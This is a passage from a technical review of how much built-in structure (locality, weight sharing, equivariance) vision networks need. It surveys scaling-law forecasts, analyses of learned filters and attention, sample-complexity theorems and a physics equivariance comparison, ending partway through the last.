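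Image GPT has no convolutions or patches, and it has to learn how positions relate to one another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its row-by-row order is still a choice about layout. According to OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the 1.4-billion-parameter version took about 2,500 GPU-days to train, while a convolutional method with similar performance took about 70. OpenAI described this as evidence that researchers can replace hand-coded knowledge with compute.

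Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, estimated how much compute the trade would take. They trained Transformers to predict pixels on JFT-300M, without labels, at resolutions of 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64. At each resolution, they trained seven networks of different shapes and sizes for each of five compute budgets. They then found the best size for each budget and fitted power laws to the results.

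For pixel Transformers classifying 32×32 images, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.56 and the best amount of data as C^0.44, where C is compute. At 64×64, the exponent for parameters rose to 0.66. Bachmann and colleagues had found that the best amount of data for plain MLPs grew faster than the best model size, and took this as a sign of weak inductive bias. The pixel Transformers also lack locality, so a missing prior doesn't always shift the balance towards data. However, the training tasks were very different, and the Transformers, unlike the MLPs, share weights across positions.

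To check the fit, Yan and colleagues trained a larger model with 3.5×10²⁰ operations, five times the largest budget in the fit. They had predicted an ImageNet accuracy of 46.39% and measured 46.41%. They then extended the curves much further:

| Training compute (operations) | Predicted accuracy at 32×32 (%) | Predicted accuracy at 64×64 (%) | Parameters at 64×64 (billions) | Images at 64×64 (billions) |
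|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 60.1 | 62.7 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 10²³ | 69.6 | 73.8 | 17.7 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁴ | 79.0 | 84.9 | 80.7 | 0.5 |

By their count, patch-based methods reach comparable accuracy with 2×10²⁰ to 5×10²⁰ operations, 2,000 to 5,000 times fewer than 10²⁴. They conclude that compute, not data, is the bottleneck, since half a billion unlabelled images are easy to find. They expect pixel-by-pixel modelling to become feasible within five years, because the compute used for the largest AI models grows four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, going from their largest run to 10²⁴ operations would take five to six years.

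The successful check is weak evidence for the forecast, which extends about 2,900 times beyond the largest run. Predicted accuracy at 64×64 pixels rises by 11.1 points with every tenfold increase in compute and would pass 100% at about 2×10²⁵ operations. The curve therefore has to flatten at some point, but the data can't show where. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the trends may change at larger scales and that they tested nothing above 64×64 pixels.

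Most of the compute in the forecast seems to be needed because the model learns without labels, not because it lacks locality. The DeiT-B that Wang and colleagues trained on single pixels at 64×64 also had no locality, but it used ImageNet's labels and heavy augmentation, and it reached 81.3% accuracy with roughly 1.5×10²¹ operations. The next-pixel curve predicts about 54% with the same compute.

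## Whether models without built-in structure learn it from data

When a network without a built-in prior does as well as one that has it, training may have taught it the same structure, for example by shrinking every weight outside a small neighbourhood of pixels, or it may have found a different way of classifying images that works equally well. If it learned the same structure, building that structure in would reduce the number of training examples needed, at little risk. But if it found a different solution, the prior may be an unnecessary restriction that excludes better networks once there is enough data.

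Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by accuracy alone, so they examine the trained weights or test how a network responds to altered images. A network that has relearned locality would have weights or attention concentrated on small regions, and one that has relearned weight sharing would repeat the same filter at many positions. Translation equivariance is easier to test by shifting an image and comparing the outputs. However, a classifier can give stable answers for shifted images without having local or shared weights.

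### Position vectors and attention in Vision Transformers

A ViT has to learn where its patches lie, and the trained position vectors show that it does. The usual test computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of every two patches i and j:

cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) = eᵢ · eⱼ / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

In a trained ViT-L/32, which cuts the image into a 7×7 grid, nearby patches have more similar position vectors than distant ones, and patches in the same row or column also have similar vectors. The network has learned the two-dimensional grid from an unstructured list of patches. This probably explains why position vectors designed to encode the grid did not improve accuracy. The exact pattern varies with the training settings.

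Knowing the grid doesn't make a network local, since attention can still draw on the whole image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far it reaches. A head is one of the parallel attention computations in a ViT layer. For a patch i, its attention distance is

dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖

where aᵢⱼ is the attention that patch i gives to patch j, and pᵢ and pⱼ are their positions in pixels. The researchers averaged this distance over 5,000 images.

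In ViTs trained on JFT-300M, some heads in the lowest layers attended locally and others globally, while all the heads in the highest layers attended globally. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the networks were much less accurate. This is fairly direct evidence that a large dataset can teach a network part of what convolution builds in, although it doesn't prove that the missing locality caused the lower accuracy.

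*ConViT* measured how the locality of attention layers changed during training. Ordinary attention layers became more local at first, then the upper layers gradually spread out again while the lower ones stayed local. In networks whose attention layers started out as convolutions, all of those layers became less local. The smallest of these networks ended up using positional information only in its first four layers, and a larger one in its first six. Training thus moved both kinds of network towards some locality near the input and less higher up.

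Raghu and colleagues also compared the features themselves, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, they took the features of the same set of images and computed the dot product for every pair of images, which gives a table of similarities. After centring the two tables, K and L, the measure is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

A value of 1 means that the similarities between images are the same in both networks, up to an overall scale. Because CKA compares only these similarities, it doesn't require the individual units of the two networks to correspond.

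The lowest quarter of the ViT's layers resembled the lower half of the ResNet's, and the next third of the ViT resembled the ResNet's upper half. The ViT's last third did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet, probably because these layers mainly process the class token. Within the ViT's first layer, the most local heads produced the features most like those of the early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as the heads became more global. This layer therefore contains both convolution-like features learned from data and features that an early convolutional layer could not compute because its window is too small.

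### Filters in Mixer and in plain MLPs

Mixer has no attention, so its learned structure is visible directly in the weights. In Mixer-B/16, each of the 384 hidden units in the first token-mixing MLP has 196 weights, one for each patch in a 14×14 grid. Tolstikhin and colleagues report that after training on JFT-300M, some units combined patches from across the whole image and others from only a small part of it.

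Many units formed pairs with opposite phases, where one had positive weights in the places the other had negative ones. Convolutional networks develop such pairs too. This is probably because the nonlinear function suppresses negative values, so a unit that responds to a pattern barely responds to its inverse, and detecting both takes two units.

The resemblance to a convolutional network is limited. "Small" here still means several patches of 16×16 pixels, and Tolstikhin and colleagues saw no clear structure in the deeper layers. The filters also depended on the training setup, and heavy augmentation strongly changed their appearance. In the first layer that processes the patches, a network with 32×32 patches learned smooth, wave-like filters, while most filters in a network with 16×16 patches had fine detail and no clear structure.

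A plain MLP would have to learn more to form a local filter, because its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. Bachmann and colleagues examined 25 first-layer units at random initialisation and after pre-training on datasets of different sizes. They displayed the 12,288 weights of each unit as a 64×64 image, keeping the largest of the three colour weights at each pixel. With data augmentation, the filters became more structured and more local as the dataset grew, but without it they remained largely structureless even after training on all of ImageNet-21k.

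These pictures help explain why augmentation improved the MLP's accuracy so much, but they are weak evidence about the network as a whole. They cover 25 of the 1,024 first-layer units, and the researchers judged locality by eye. The researchers also didn't test whether the same filter recurred at different positions, which would be the sign that the network had learned weight sharing.

### How image statistics can produce local filters

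Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found conditions under which a fully connected network learns local filters without augmentation or a special training method. They used synthetic images so they could control the image statistics exactly.

To make an image, they drew a 28×28 grid of random values z from a Gaussian distribution in which nearby pixels tended to have similar values. The correlation between two pixels depended only on the distance between them, so the statistics were the same everywhere in the image. They then passed every value through an S-shaped function ψ:

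x = ψ(gz) / Z(g)

Z(g) keeps the overall contrast constant. When the gain g is small, ψ is almost a straight line and the image stays blurry. When g is large, most pixels move towards one of two extreme values, and sharp edges appear between light and dark regions. The images came in two classes, one with finer blotches (a correlation length of 2.8 pixels) and one with coarser blotches (5.6 pixels). A network with 100 hidden units had to tell them apart, with a new image at every training step.

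It reached more than 98% accuracy, and about half the units developed local filters. The other half developed wave patterns that extended across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured the difference with the inverse participation ratio of a unit's weights:

IPR(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)²

The ratio is 1/k for a unit that spreads its weight evenly over k pixels and ignores the rest, so it is about 0.001 for a unit covering all 784 pixels and 0.05 for one covering 20. During training, the ratio rose sharply for the local units and stayed very small for the others.

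The control experiment used Gaussian images with the same average and the same correlation between every pair of pixels as the originals, but without the sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate on them, but it developed no local filters. In both sets of images, the statistics were the same at every position, so this symmetry alone can't produce local filters. The cause must be something that correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture, such as edges, along which many pixels change together. Photographs are full of edges, and researchers have long regarded such non-Gaussian statistics as characteristic of natural images.

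A simplified model with a single unit shows how this works. Leaving out the averaging over the two classes, its weights w change during training according to

dw/dt = a C w + c ΔT(w, w, w)

Here C contains the correlations between pairs of pixels, and a and c are coefficients. ΔT describes relations among groups of four pixels that the pairwise correlations don't account for, and it is zero for Gaussian images. The first term alone produces a filter made of a few waves that span the image, because C is the same at every position. The second term makes the filter local. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the non-Gaussian contribution, the filter stayed spread out however high they set the gain.

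The fully connected network also developed a form of weight sharing. Its local filters had similar shapes but different centres, and they covered the whole input once the network had about as many hidden units as pixels. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data. In this experiment, the fully connected network therefore relearned at least part of the convolutional solution.

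Ingrosso and Goldt used a very large amount of data for such a simple task. Their experiments with a fixed training set used 100,000 images per pixel, or 40 million images of 20×20 pixels. That is more than three times as many images as the plain MLPs had at 64×64 pixels. They didn't establish that so many were necessary, but they found that the local structure in ΔT becomes detectable only with enough samples. They also acknowledge that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure by themselves in ordinary image classification.

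Their result suggests why the plain MLP needed augmentation. Photographs have edges, but their statistics vary across the image because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Random crops move the subjects around, which makes the statistics more similar across positions, as in the synthetic images. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Measuring learned equivariance

Weights are hard to compare across architectures, but every classifier can be tested on shifted images. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, did this with very small shifts. Let Tₜ be the operation that moves an image by a distance t. For an equivariant network f, T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x) equals f(x), because moving the output back undoes the shift. The Lie derivative measures how quickly this breaks down as the image starts to move:

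𝓛f(x) = lim (t→0) [T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x) − f(x)] / t

A complete classifier outputs class scores, which have no position to shift back, so the formula gives the rate at which the scores change as the image shifts. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖𝓛f(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. It is zero if the symmetry holds exactly for small shifts.

Gruver and colleagues computed the equivariance error for 410 trained classifiers, including convolutional networks, ViTs and MLP-based designs such as Mixer. More accurate networks had lower error. Convolutional networks did not differ significantly from other networks of equal accuracy, so accuracy predicted learned equivariance better than architecture did. The same pattern held for rotation and shearing, and for shifts of up to 10 pixels.

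Convolutional networks have no clear advantage in this test because convolution guarantees equivariance only for shifts by whole pixels. For smaller shifts, aliasing disrupts it. Nonlinear functions and downsampling leave detail too fine for a layer's grid, and this detail reappears as false, coarser patterns that move by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction when the image shifts. Aliasing also affects ViTs and Mixers, where cutting the image into patches contributes most to the error.

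Designers can reduce aliasing by blurring features before lowering their resolution. Gruver and colleagues found that this lowered the error of a ResNet-50, but larger networks, more data and better training recipes could lower it at least as much. One such recipe relied heavily on blending images, which has no obvious connection to shifting them.

The learned symmetry was weaker on unfamiliar images. Networks had a higher error on ImageNet's test images than on its training images, and an even higher error on medical images of tissue and retinas. The error grew by similar amounts for convolutional networks and ViTs, even though a built-in prior doesn't depend on the training data.

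Rotation is a harder test of whether learning can replace built-in structure, because some networks are designed to have exact rotational symmetry. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained ViT on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, while six specially designed networks misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%. Pre-training and fine-tuning therefore made up for most of the ViT's lack of built-in rotational symmetry, but the best specialized network still made 40% fewer errors.

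These results describe how networks respond to small changes in an image, and they don't include a plain MLP that takes the image as input in one flat list. They don't show that a ViT with a low error has convolution-like weights.

### Comparisons with brains and between models

Two 2026 studies test for convergence at a larger scale. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared over 600 vision models with eight sets of brain recordings from macaques and humans looking at pictures. For each model, they fitted a linear formula to predict brain responses from the model's features. The alignment score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new pictures, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

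With little pre-training data, the alignment score depended strongly on architecture. CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the visual cortex, scored high with minimal pre-training, while ViTs scored lower. The differences between architectures shrank with more data. Some narrowing would be expected anyway, because alignment levelled off as training grew and all the models were approaching a limit. But a common limit alone can't explain why some ViTs overtook CORnet-S at larger scales.

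Architecture still affected how the models responded to further training. When Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned networks on the brain recordings, ViT-S usually became better aligned, while ConvNeXt-S and ResNet-50 gained little or got worse. Networks with similar scores before fine-tuning can therefore differ in ways the score doesn't capture.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared models with each other. They ran 162 models on 22,248 pictures of objects and took the features from the layer before the output. For each model, they computed a table S of similarities between pictures and approximated it as

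S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, such as "animal" or "food", and its entries give the strength of that property in each picture. They then matched each dimension with a counterpart in every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with these counterparts, corrected for chance. The highest score was 0.54, while separate analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84. The most universal dimensions mostly corresponded to kinds of object, and people could rarely interpret the least universal ones.

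To isolate the effect of architecture, the researchers compared 64 models trained to classify ImageNet: 34 convolutional networks, 21 Transformers, 6 Mixers and 3 hybrids. They found no significant difference in universality between architectures (p = 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons). This does not rule out a difference, because architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation (95% confidence interval up to 29%) and there were few Mixers and hybrids. All the models had also learned to separate the same 1,000 classes, which would encourage similar features near the output even if the earlier layers differed.

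Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete". Removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one. Different architectures seem to learn many of the same object categories, but also much that is specific to each.

### Similar representations at unequal accuracy and cost

Similar representations don't imply equal accuracy, because measures of similarity mostly reflect broad distinctions. Two networks may both place dogs closer to wolves than to trucks, while only one can tell two breeds of terrier apart. Across 101 models, Mahner and colleagues found practically no correlation between universality and ImageNet accuracy (ρ = −0.04). Brain alignment rose with accuracy during ordinary training, but when Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S on brain recordings, its average alignment rose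 from 0.529 to 0.535 while its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

Models with similar representations can still differ in how much data and compute they need. In the brain comparison, several well-known models had similar alignment despite large differences in size and training data. A network that has to learn a prior needs examples and compute to do so, and it may also need more compute after training. A dense layer that had learned a convolution perfectly would still do far more arithmetic than the convolution, nearly all of it multiplication by zero, unless someone removed the unused connections.

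## How much data built-in structure saves in theory, 2020 to 2026

A network that has to learn locality or weight sharing from data needs extra examples. Experiments on photographs can't show exactly how many, because nobody can write down the true rule connecting a picture to its label. Theorists have instead invented tasks with a known rule and calculated how many examples each kind of network needs to learn it.

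If the scaling exponent β is the same with and without the prior, a network without the prior needs a fixed multiple m of the data to match one with it, at any scale. When both are trained on the same amount of data, the network without the prior has m^β times the reducible error. With β = 0.35, the exponent fitted to plain MLPs limited by data, a network that needs 196 times as many images has 6.3 times the reducible error.

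The prior may instead change the exponent β. If β is 0.35 with the prior and 0.25 without it, and the factor a is the same, a network without the prior needs N^1.4 images to match a network with the prior trained on N. That is 250 times as many images when N is one million and 4,000 times as many when N is one billion, so no fixed multiple of the data is enough at every N.

Most theorems on the subject give m as a function of the number of pixels. This m is constant at a fixed resolution, though it may be enormous, and it grows with image size.

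### Why a plain MLP has to learn every rotated version of a task

Li and colleagues started from the fact that applying the same rotation to every image's list of pixel values doesn't affect how well a plain MLP learns, if it is trained by gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights. Such a rotation replaces each pixel value with a mixture of all of them and preserves the dot product of any two images, which is different from turning the picture.

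A toy task shows why an algorithm that is indifferent to rotations needs more training data. Each image has d pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is that pixel's sign. Adding up the pixels solves the task. But an algorithm that is indifferent to rotations can base its prediction for a new image only on the training labels and the dot products between images. If it has been trained on fewer than d/2 images, then at least half the time the new image's nonzero pixel was zero in every training image. The new image's dot products with the training images are then all zero, whatever its label, so the prediction is no better than chance. The algorithm's overall error rate is therefore at least a quarter.

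The main result uses images of 2d independent Gaussian values. The label depends on whether the squares of the first d values add up to more than the squares of the other d. The argument has four steps:

1. Gaussian images have the same distribution after any rotation, so the algorithm does equally well on the original task and on every rotated version of it. If n examples are enough for one, they are enough for all.
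2. Because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the rotated versions include every rule of the form sign(uᵀUv), where u and v are the two halves of the image and U is any d×d rotation matrix.
3. Such a matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free numbers, so the number of clearly different rules is at least a constant raised to the power d(d − 1)/2.
4. The images look the same under every rule, so only the labels carry information, at most one bit each. Identifying one rule among so many takes a number of labels proportional to d².

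A small convolutional network that squares its filter responses and adds them up within each half of the input needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on d, the number of input values. The minimum for an MLP grows with d², so going from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels multiplies the number of input values by 49 and the MLP's minimum number of examples by 2,401.

The quadratic bound covers stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum and ordinary weight decay, for a fully connected network of any depth and width. It doesn't cover Adam or AdaGrad, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, so that training is unaffected only by reorderings and sign flips of the pixels. For these optimizers, Li and colleagues used the task of distinguishing two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels separated by one other pixel. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples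 to reach an average error of 25%. A convolutional network can learn to solve the task perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability.

The quadratic bound doesn't apply to the most accurate plain MLPs either, because they were trained with Lion or β-LASSO, which also treat each weight separately and so aren't rotation-invariant.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to decide which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones on both Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10 images. Their advantage is therefore not limited to Gaussian inputs, although the labels were still artificial.

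### Separate savings from locality and weight sharing

*Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) extended the symmetry argument to locally connected networks, which have locality without weight sharing. Its images have 4d values, and each filter covers two of them. A locally connected network learns equally well if the two values within any window are swapped. With 2d windows, this gives 2^(2d) versions of the task, so the network needs a number of examples proportional to d. A fully connected network needs a number proportional to d², while a convolutional network can learn the task with about log²d.

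The bound for locally connected networks holds for both SGD and Adam, but the bound for fully connected networks holds only for SGD. The figure for convolutional networks assumes that training reaches the lowest possible penalized error, which real training may not do.

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* analyses a task closer to recognizing an object. Each image has k patches of d values. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise, and the others contain only noise. The network has to identify the pattern's sign. The last column of the table uses the dimensions of an ordinary ViT, 196 patches of 768 values each. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the noise level, so it shows only how the data requirements compare.

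| Network | Examples needed | With k = 196 and d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least k²d | 29.5 million |
| Locally connected | Between kd and k(k + d) | 151,000 to 189,000 |
| Convolutional | At most k + d | 964 |

Every network needs about d examples to learn a pattern with d values. The fully connected network has to learn the pattern again for each of the k positions, which multiplies the requirement by k. At each position it also has to search all kd input values instead of d, which multiplies it by k again. A locally connected network avoids the search because its windows already match the patches, and a convolutional network also learns the pattern only once. The extra k in the convolutional network's k + d may be an artefact of how the proof analyses gradient descent.

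In this example, locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 156. If the image doubles in width and height while the patches stay the same size, k becomes four times larger and the fully connected network needs 16 times as many examples.

Weight sharing saves data only if the pattern can appear in different positions from image to image. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks (2020)* considers a label that depends on a few neighbouring values at one fixed location. A locally connected network, which does not share weights, learns this task as well as a convolutional one. Photographs fall between a fixed position and a fully variable one, since objects can appear anywhere but photographers tend to centre them.

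### Locality and the learning-curve exponent

All these results give the number of examples needed to reach one level of error. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, calculated how the error keeps falling as the training set grows. They studied kernel regression, which predicts the value for a new input from how similar that input is to the training inputs. Kernel regression also describes very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training.

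The target in their model is a sum over P patches. Each patch contributes the value of the same unknown function g, which depends on t neighbouring inputs. If the learner's filters cover s inputs, with s at least as large as t, the error after N examples is proportional to

N^(−α/s)

where α measures how smooth g is. The size of the whole image doesn't appear.

Writing g as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, explains the exponent. N examples determine roughly the N coarsest waves. With s input variables, the number of waves up to frequency f grows as f^s, so N examples determine the waves up to f = N^(1/s). The error from the finer waves is proportional to f^(−α), which gives N^(−α/s).

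With α = 1 and a filter of 3×3 grey pixels, the exponent is 1/9, and halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many examples. A learner without locality has a filter as large as the image. For a grey image of 32×32 pixels, the exponent is 1/1,024, and halving the error takes 2^1,024 times as many examples, a number with 309 digits. Theorists call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

Weight sharing has a far smaller effect. A locally connected learner has to learn g separately at each of the P positions, so its error is proportional to (N/P)^(−α/s). The exponent is the same as for the convolutional learner, but the locally connected learner needs P times as much data to reach the same error.

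If the filter is too small (s < t), the learner can't represent the target, and its error levels off above zero. An unsuitable prior can therefore create the kind of ceiling that many researchers expected convolutional networks to have. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, reports that convolutional networks in the infinite-width limit can adapt to the spatial scale of a local target.

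Simulations with nine input values matched the predicted exponents with as few as 100 to 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the error also fell faster for kernels with smaller filters.

The kernel model probably exaggerates how much more data a model needs without locality. Unlike a real MLP, a kernel can't adjust its features to learn which inputs matter, and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. For the plain MLPs of Bachmann and colleagues, which have 12,288 inputs, the formula would give an exponent of about 0.00008 if α were 1, far below the fitted 0.35.

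### The exact saving from weight sharing

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analysed networks that do learn their features. They used a teacher–student model, in which a teacher network with fixed weights produces the labels and a student network learns from them. Unlike the teachers in distillation, this teacher is not trained. It represents the true rule, which the researchers know because they chose it.

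Each input has P positions arranged in a ring, with D features at each position. This resembles a deep layer of a convolutional network, which has few positions but many channels. The teacher applies one filter, k_t positions wide, at every position p and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σₚ g(w · x₍ₚ₎)

Here x₍ₚ₎ contains the features in the window that starts at p, w is the filter, and g is an S-shaped function. The two students, one convolutional and one locally connected, have filters k_s positions wide and train by SGD on a new example at every step. As D grows, random fluctuations average out, and both students' errors follow exact differential equations. Simulations with D = 1,000 already agreed closely with these equations.

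If the features at different positions are uncorrelated, the errors after n examples satisfy

E_unshared(P · n) = E_shared(n)

Both students go through the same sequence of error values, but the unshared one needs exactly P times as many examples to reach each value. With P = 4, it needs 40,000 examples to reach the error that the shared one reaches after 10,000. With P = 196, the number of patches in a typical ViT, it would need 1.96 million. The 1.96 million figure is only an illustration, since the theory assumes that D is much larger than P.

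The factor is P because each example contributes to the shared filter's gradient from every position, but to each unshared filter's gradient from only one. The result holds for any filter width from k_t up to the whole ring. When the filters span the whole ring, the unshared student is an ordinary fully connected network and the shared student has no locality either, so the factor measures the value of weight sharing alone.

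Locality had a smaller effect in this model. The number of examples needed was proportional to D for a student whose filter was as wide as the teacher's, and to D log D for a student with a wider filter. A wider filter can hold a copy of the teacher's filter at several offsets, and at first the student has not settled on one of the offsets that are mirror images of each other. The random starting weights give one of them an advantage of order 1/√D, which grows exponentially and so takes a time proportional to log D to become decisive.

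Mori and Weber found this by solving the equations numerically and have not proved it. The penalty is mild, since log D only doubles when D goes from a thousand to a million. The result probably differs from the kernel model's because a student that learns its features can shrink unneeded weights.

### When positions are correlated

Different parts of a photograph are related. Mori and Weber modelled this by giving every pair of positions the same correlation c, and the exact factor of P no longer held. In one example with P = 4 and c = 0.5, the unshared student learned faster than the shared one at the same learning rate.

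The unshared student also ended up with a lower error at the same small learning rate η. With label noise of size σ and a teacher whose weights have mean square T, the final errors are approximately

E_unshared = (ησ²/π) · P/√(1 + 2T)

E_shared = E_unshared + (ησ²/π) · P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)

With T = 1 and c = 0.5, the final error of the student with a shared filter is 2.3 times that of the student with separate filters for P = 4, and 88 times for P = 196. A shared filter has the same error at every position, so its errors add up when the positions are correlated, while the errors of separate filters partly cancel.

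However, both errors are proportional to the learning rate, and the best rate is lower for the shared student. When Mori and Weber tuned the rate separately for each student and each length of training, the unshared student did better in short runs with strong correlations, and the shared one did better in long runs. The correlation at which the two students performed equally well rose roughly in proportion to the number of examples. The shared filter thus needed a long run to show its advantage, contrary to the usual expectation that a prior helps most when data is scarce.

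### Augmentation in place of weight sharing

Training on shifted copies of each image is another way to teach a network that position doesn't matter. Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* that, in their model, this saves as much data as weight sharing. The function to be learned sums the responses of one hidden filter at r cyclic shifts of an input with d values, where r is smaller than √d. They compared a network with a shared filter, a network with separate filters, and the same separate-filter network trained on all r shifts of every example.

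For one class of targets, the network with shared filters and the network trained with augmentation both need about d^(p−1) examples before a learned filter clearly resembles the hidden one. A network with separate filters and no augmentation needs r times as many. The number p, which is at least 3 here, depends on the target's nonlinear function and is higher when the early training signal is weaker. With 10,000 inputs and r = 50 shifts, either sharing filters or using augmentation reduces the data requirement about 50-fold.

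Augmentation averages over the shifts, which removes much of the noise from the training steps without changing their average direction, so the augmented network can take steps r times as large. But it also has to calculate r gradients for every example, which cancels the saving in compute. Augmentation likewise reduced the number of images that the ViTs of Steiner and colleagues needed, but not the compute.

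This supports the view that augmentation gave the plain MLPs part of what convolution builds in. But the proof assumes training on every possible shift of every example, whereas ordinary training uses one random crop at a time. Waber and colleagues also proved their lower bounds only for particular learning rates and one form of SGD, so another method might need fewer examples.

### From artificial tasks to photographs

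The theories differ on which prior saves more data, and experiments don't clearly support one answer. Neyshabur's shallow network lost far more accuracy when he removed locality than when he removed weight sharing. That fits the kernel model better than the hidden-pattern task, where both priors reduce the data needed by about the same factor. But Neyshabur used augmentation throughout, which may have replaced much of the benefit of weight sharing. Transformers that treat every pixel as a token are harder to reconcile with the kernel model, because they share weights but do well without locality. However, they learn their features, so a theory of fixed features may not apply to them.

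In some experiments, a better architecture lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper, as would happen if it reduced the data needed by a fixed factor. These experiments don't measure that factor for a plain MLP on photographs, and it can't be calculated from the theorems because they leave out constants or assume much simpler data.

Independent Gaussian inputs are probably the least realistic assumption. They carry no information about which pixels are neighbours, so a network can learn the layout only from the labels. Photographs do carry this information, and Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected networks formed local filters when trained on images with edges but not on Gaussian images. The bounds for fully connected networks may therefore overstate how many labelled photographs a plain MLP needs. Mori and Weber allow correlated inputs, but every pair of positions has the same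 correlation, so the correlations don't indicate which positions are close together.

Mori and Weber also use every example only once, as do Waber and colleagues. The number of examples then equals the number of training steps, so a network that appears to need P times as many examples might instead need P times as many steps. Bachmann and colleagues went through their images up to 800 times. The symmetry bounds of Li and colleagues hold for any number of passes over the same data, but they assume training without augmentation, and random crops break the symmetry they depend on.

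The target rules in these models match a convolutional network's assumptions perfectly, so the assumptions can't do any harm. If they are only roughly right for photographs, they could reduce the data needed by a large factor at first but still leave an error that more data can't remove, as the undersized filters did in the kernel model.

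## Whether a prior's value shrinks or grows with scale in other fields, 2024 to 2026

Theorists can invent tasks that match a prior perfectly, and some real tasks in physics and chemistry come close because the laws of nature don't depend on which way an observer faces. Researchers in these fields have trained networks with and without built-in symmetry over several orders of magnitude of compute and fitted scaling laws to both. No one appears to have made the same comparison between plain MLPs and convolutional networks on photographs.

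### What the bitter lesson claims

People often describe the success of Vision Transformers as an example of the bitter lesson. The phrase comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods which exploit growing computation win in the long run, "and by a large margin". He sees the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning.

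Sutton's essay does not clearly support an argument against convolution. He says that hand-designed vision methods, such as programs that search for edges, lost to modern networks that use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But he later lists space and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and he gives no rule for telling useful structure from harmful knowledge.

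Sutton also compares whole research programmes over decades, not two architectures with the same budget. He assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper and doesn't discuss tasks where data runs out first. But his claim that built-in knowledge eventually "plateaus and even inhibits further progress" has a testable counterpart in scaling laws, where a harmful prior would produce a higher error floor or a flatter curve. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which connected the essay with a growing preference for massive computing power over specialized network structure.

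### A roughly constant advantage in rigid-body physics

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares two Transformers on predicting how solid objects move and collide. Each simulated scene has 3 to 10 objects whose surfaces are made of small triangles, on average about 5,500 per scene. Each network receives the scene at two moments and predicts where every corner of every triangle will be at the next. If the whole scene rotates, including the direction of gravity, the correct answer rotates with it. One network, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections by design. For rotations, this means that its prediction f satisfies f(Rx) = R f(x) for every scene x and rotation R. The other, a standard Transformer, has to learn all three symmetries.

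The standard Transformer still had other priors. Both networks treated the triangles as an unordered set, used information about which triangles belonged to the same object, and moved each object as a rigid body. The comparison therefore measures the value of one kind of symmetry in networks that already have a lot of structure.

Brehmer and colleagues trained both with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and practically unlimited data. For N parameters and D training tokens (one per triangle), they fitted the loss L as

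L_standard = 1.27/N^0.909 + 0.202/D^0.379

L_equivariant = 0.000282/N^0.348 + 469/D^0.734

Choosing the best N and D for each compute budget C gives

L_standard = 1.03/C^0.268

L_equivariant = 0.14/C^0.236

The formulas have no irreducible error, because the simulated physics is deterministic and including one did not improve predictions of held-out runs.

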